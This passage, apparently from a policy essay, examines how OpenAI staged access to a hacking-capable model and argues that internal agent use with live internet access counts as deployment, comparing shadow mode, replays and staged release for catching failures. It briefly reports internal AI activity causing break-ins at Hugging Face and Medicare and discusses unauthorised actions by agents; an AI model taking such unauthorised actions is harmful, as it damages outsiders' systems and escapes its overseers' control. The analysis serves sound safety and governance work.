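OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking and staged access to it by ability. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model would be broadly available soon, but that its most advanced hacking abilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue (OpenAI).

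Trusted partners can show OpenAI how much Astra helps people protect real networks and how often its safeguards block honest work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate activity by mistake. But these partners can't show how criminals would try to get around the safeguards, because OpenAI chose them to exclude criminals. If one customer in 10,000 intends serious misuse, even a random group of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. The safeguards first face ordinary attackers in the public version, which has far more users.

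There is also commercial pressure to widen access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sees sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

### Internal use as exposure

Keeping a product inside the company protects the public if the product can affect only its users, but an agent with internet access can affect anyone whose systems it reaches. If 50 employees each run 20 agents for ten hours, they use 10,000 agent-hours, the same as 10,000 customers each using one agent for an hour. If the agents have the same access and safeguards, the danger to outsiders is about the same. Internal agents may be more dangerous per hour, because developers often test them with safeguards off.

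OpenAI's staff trial shows that having few users does little to limit exposure. The company closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One entry that built on it came from an Anthropic model that another company was testing. The result was harmless, and perhaps useful, but OpenAI could not take it back. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare show that internal activity can also do harm.

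OpenAI now accepts this point. It wrote in September that the risk of unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to release, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training. An agent in a sealed environment with simulated tools creates little exposure as long as the seal holds. Internal use with a live connection should count as deployment. It should have a limit on severity set in advance and someone ready to tell outsiders when it fails.

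### What each technique changes

| Condition | Shadow mode and replays | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Failures can be seen and counted | Easier for wrong choices, with exact exposure; the consequences stay hidden | Shows consequences, but small groups miss rare faults |
| Severity has a limit | Hardly needed, if the candidate truly cannot act | Fewer failures at once; the worst single failure is just as bad |
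| Harms can be traced to a cause | Easier, because both versions get the same input | Easier if similar people without access serve as a comparison |
| The system stays stable and data reach outsiders | Engineers can study a fixed candidate while customers use the old version; the company keeps the data | The company decides how long each stage lasts and what to publish |
| Fixes can be required and checked | Fixes are cheaper before release, but nobody can require them | The company decides when to widen access, unless a regulator controls permits |

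A developer could learn more from a staged release by choosing some of the early users by lottery. The applicants who lost would be a fair comparison group, since they would differ from the winners only by chance. Tesla instead selected early drivers by safety score, which made them different from everyone else. A lottery would expose less careful people to the software sooner, so it suits products whose worst failure is mild.

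Outsiders can run a weaker version of the replay. Williams and colleagues did so with 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat, a public dataset, in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and the replays identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An independent group could use this method to question a developer's claim that a new model behaves better, but before release it would need the developer to give it access to the model.
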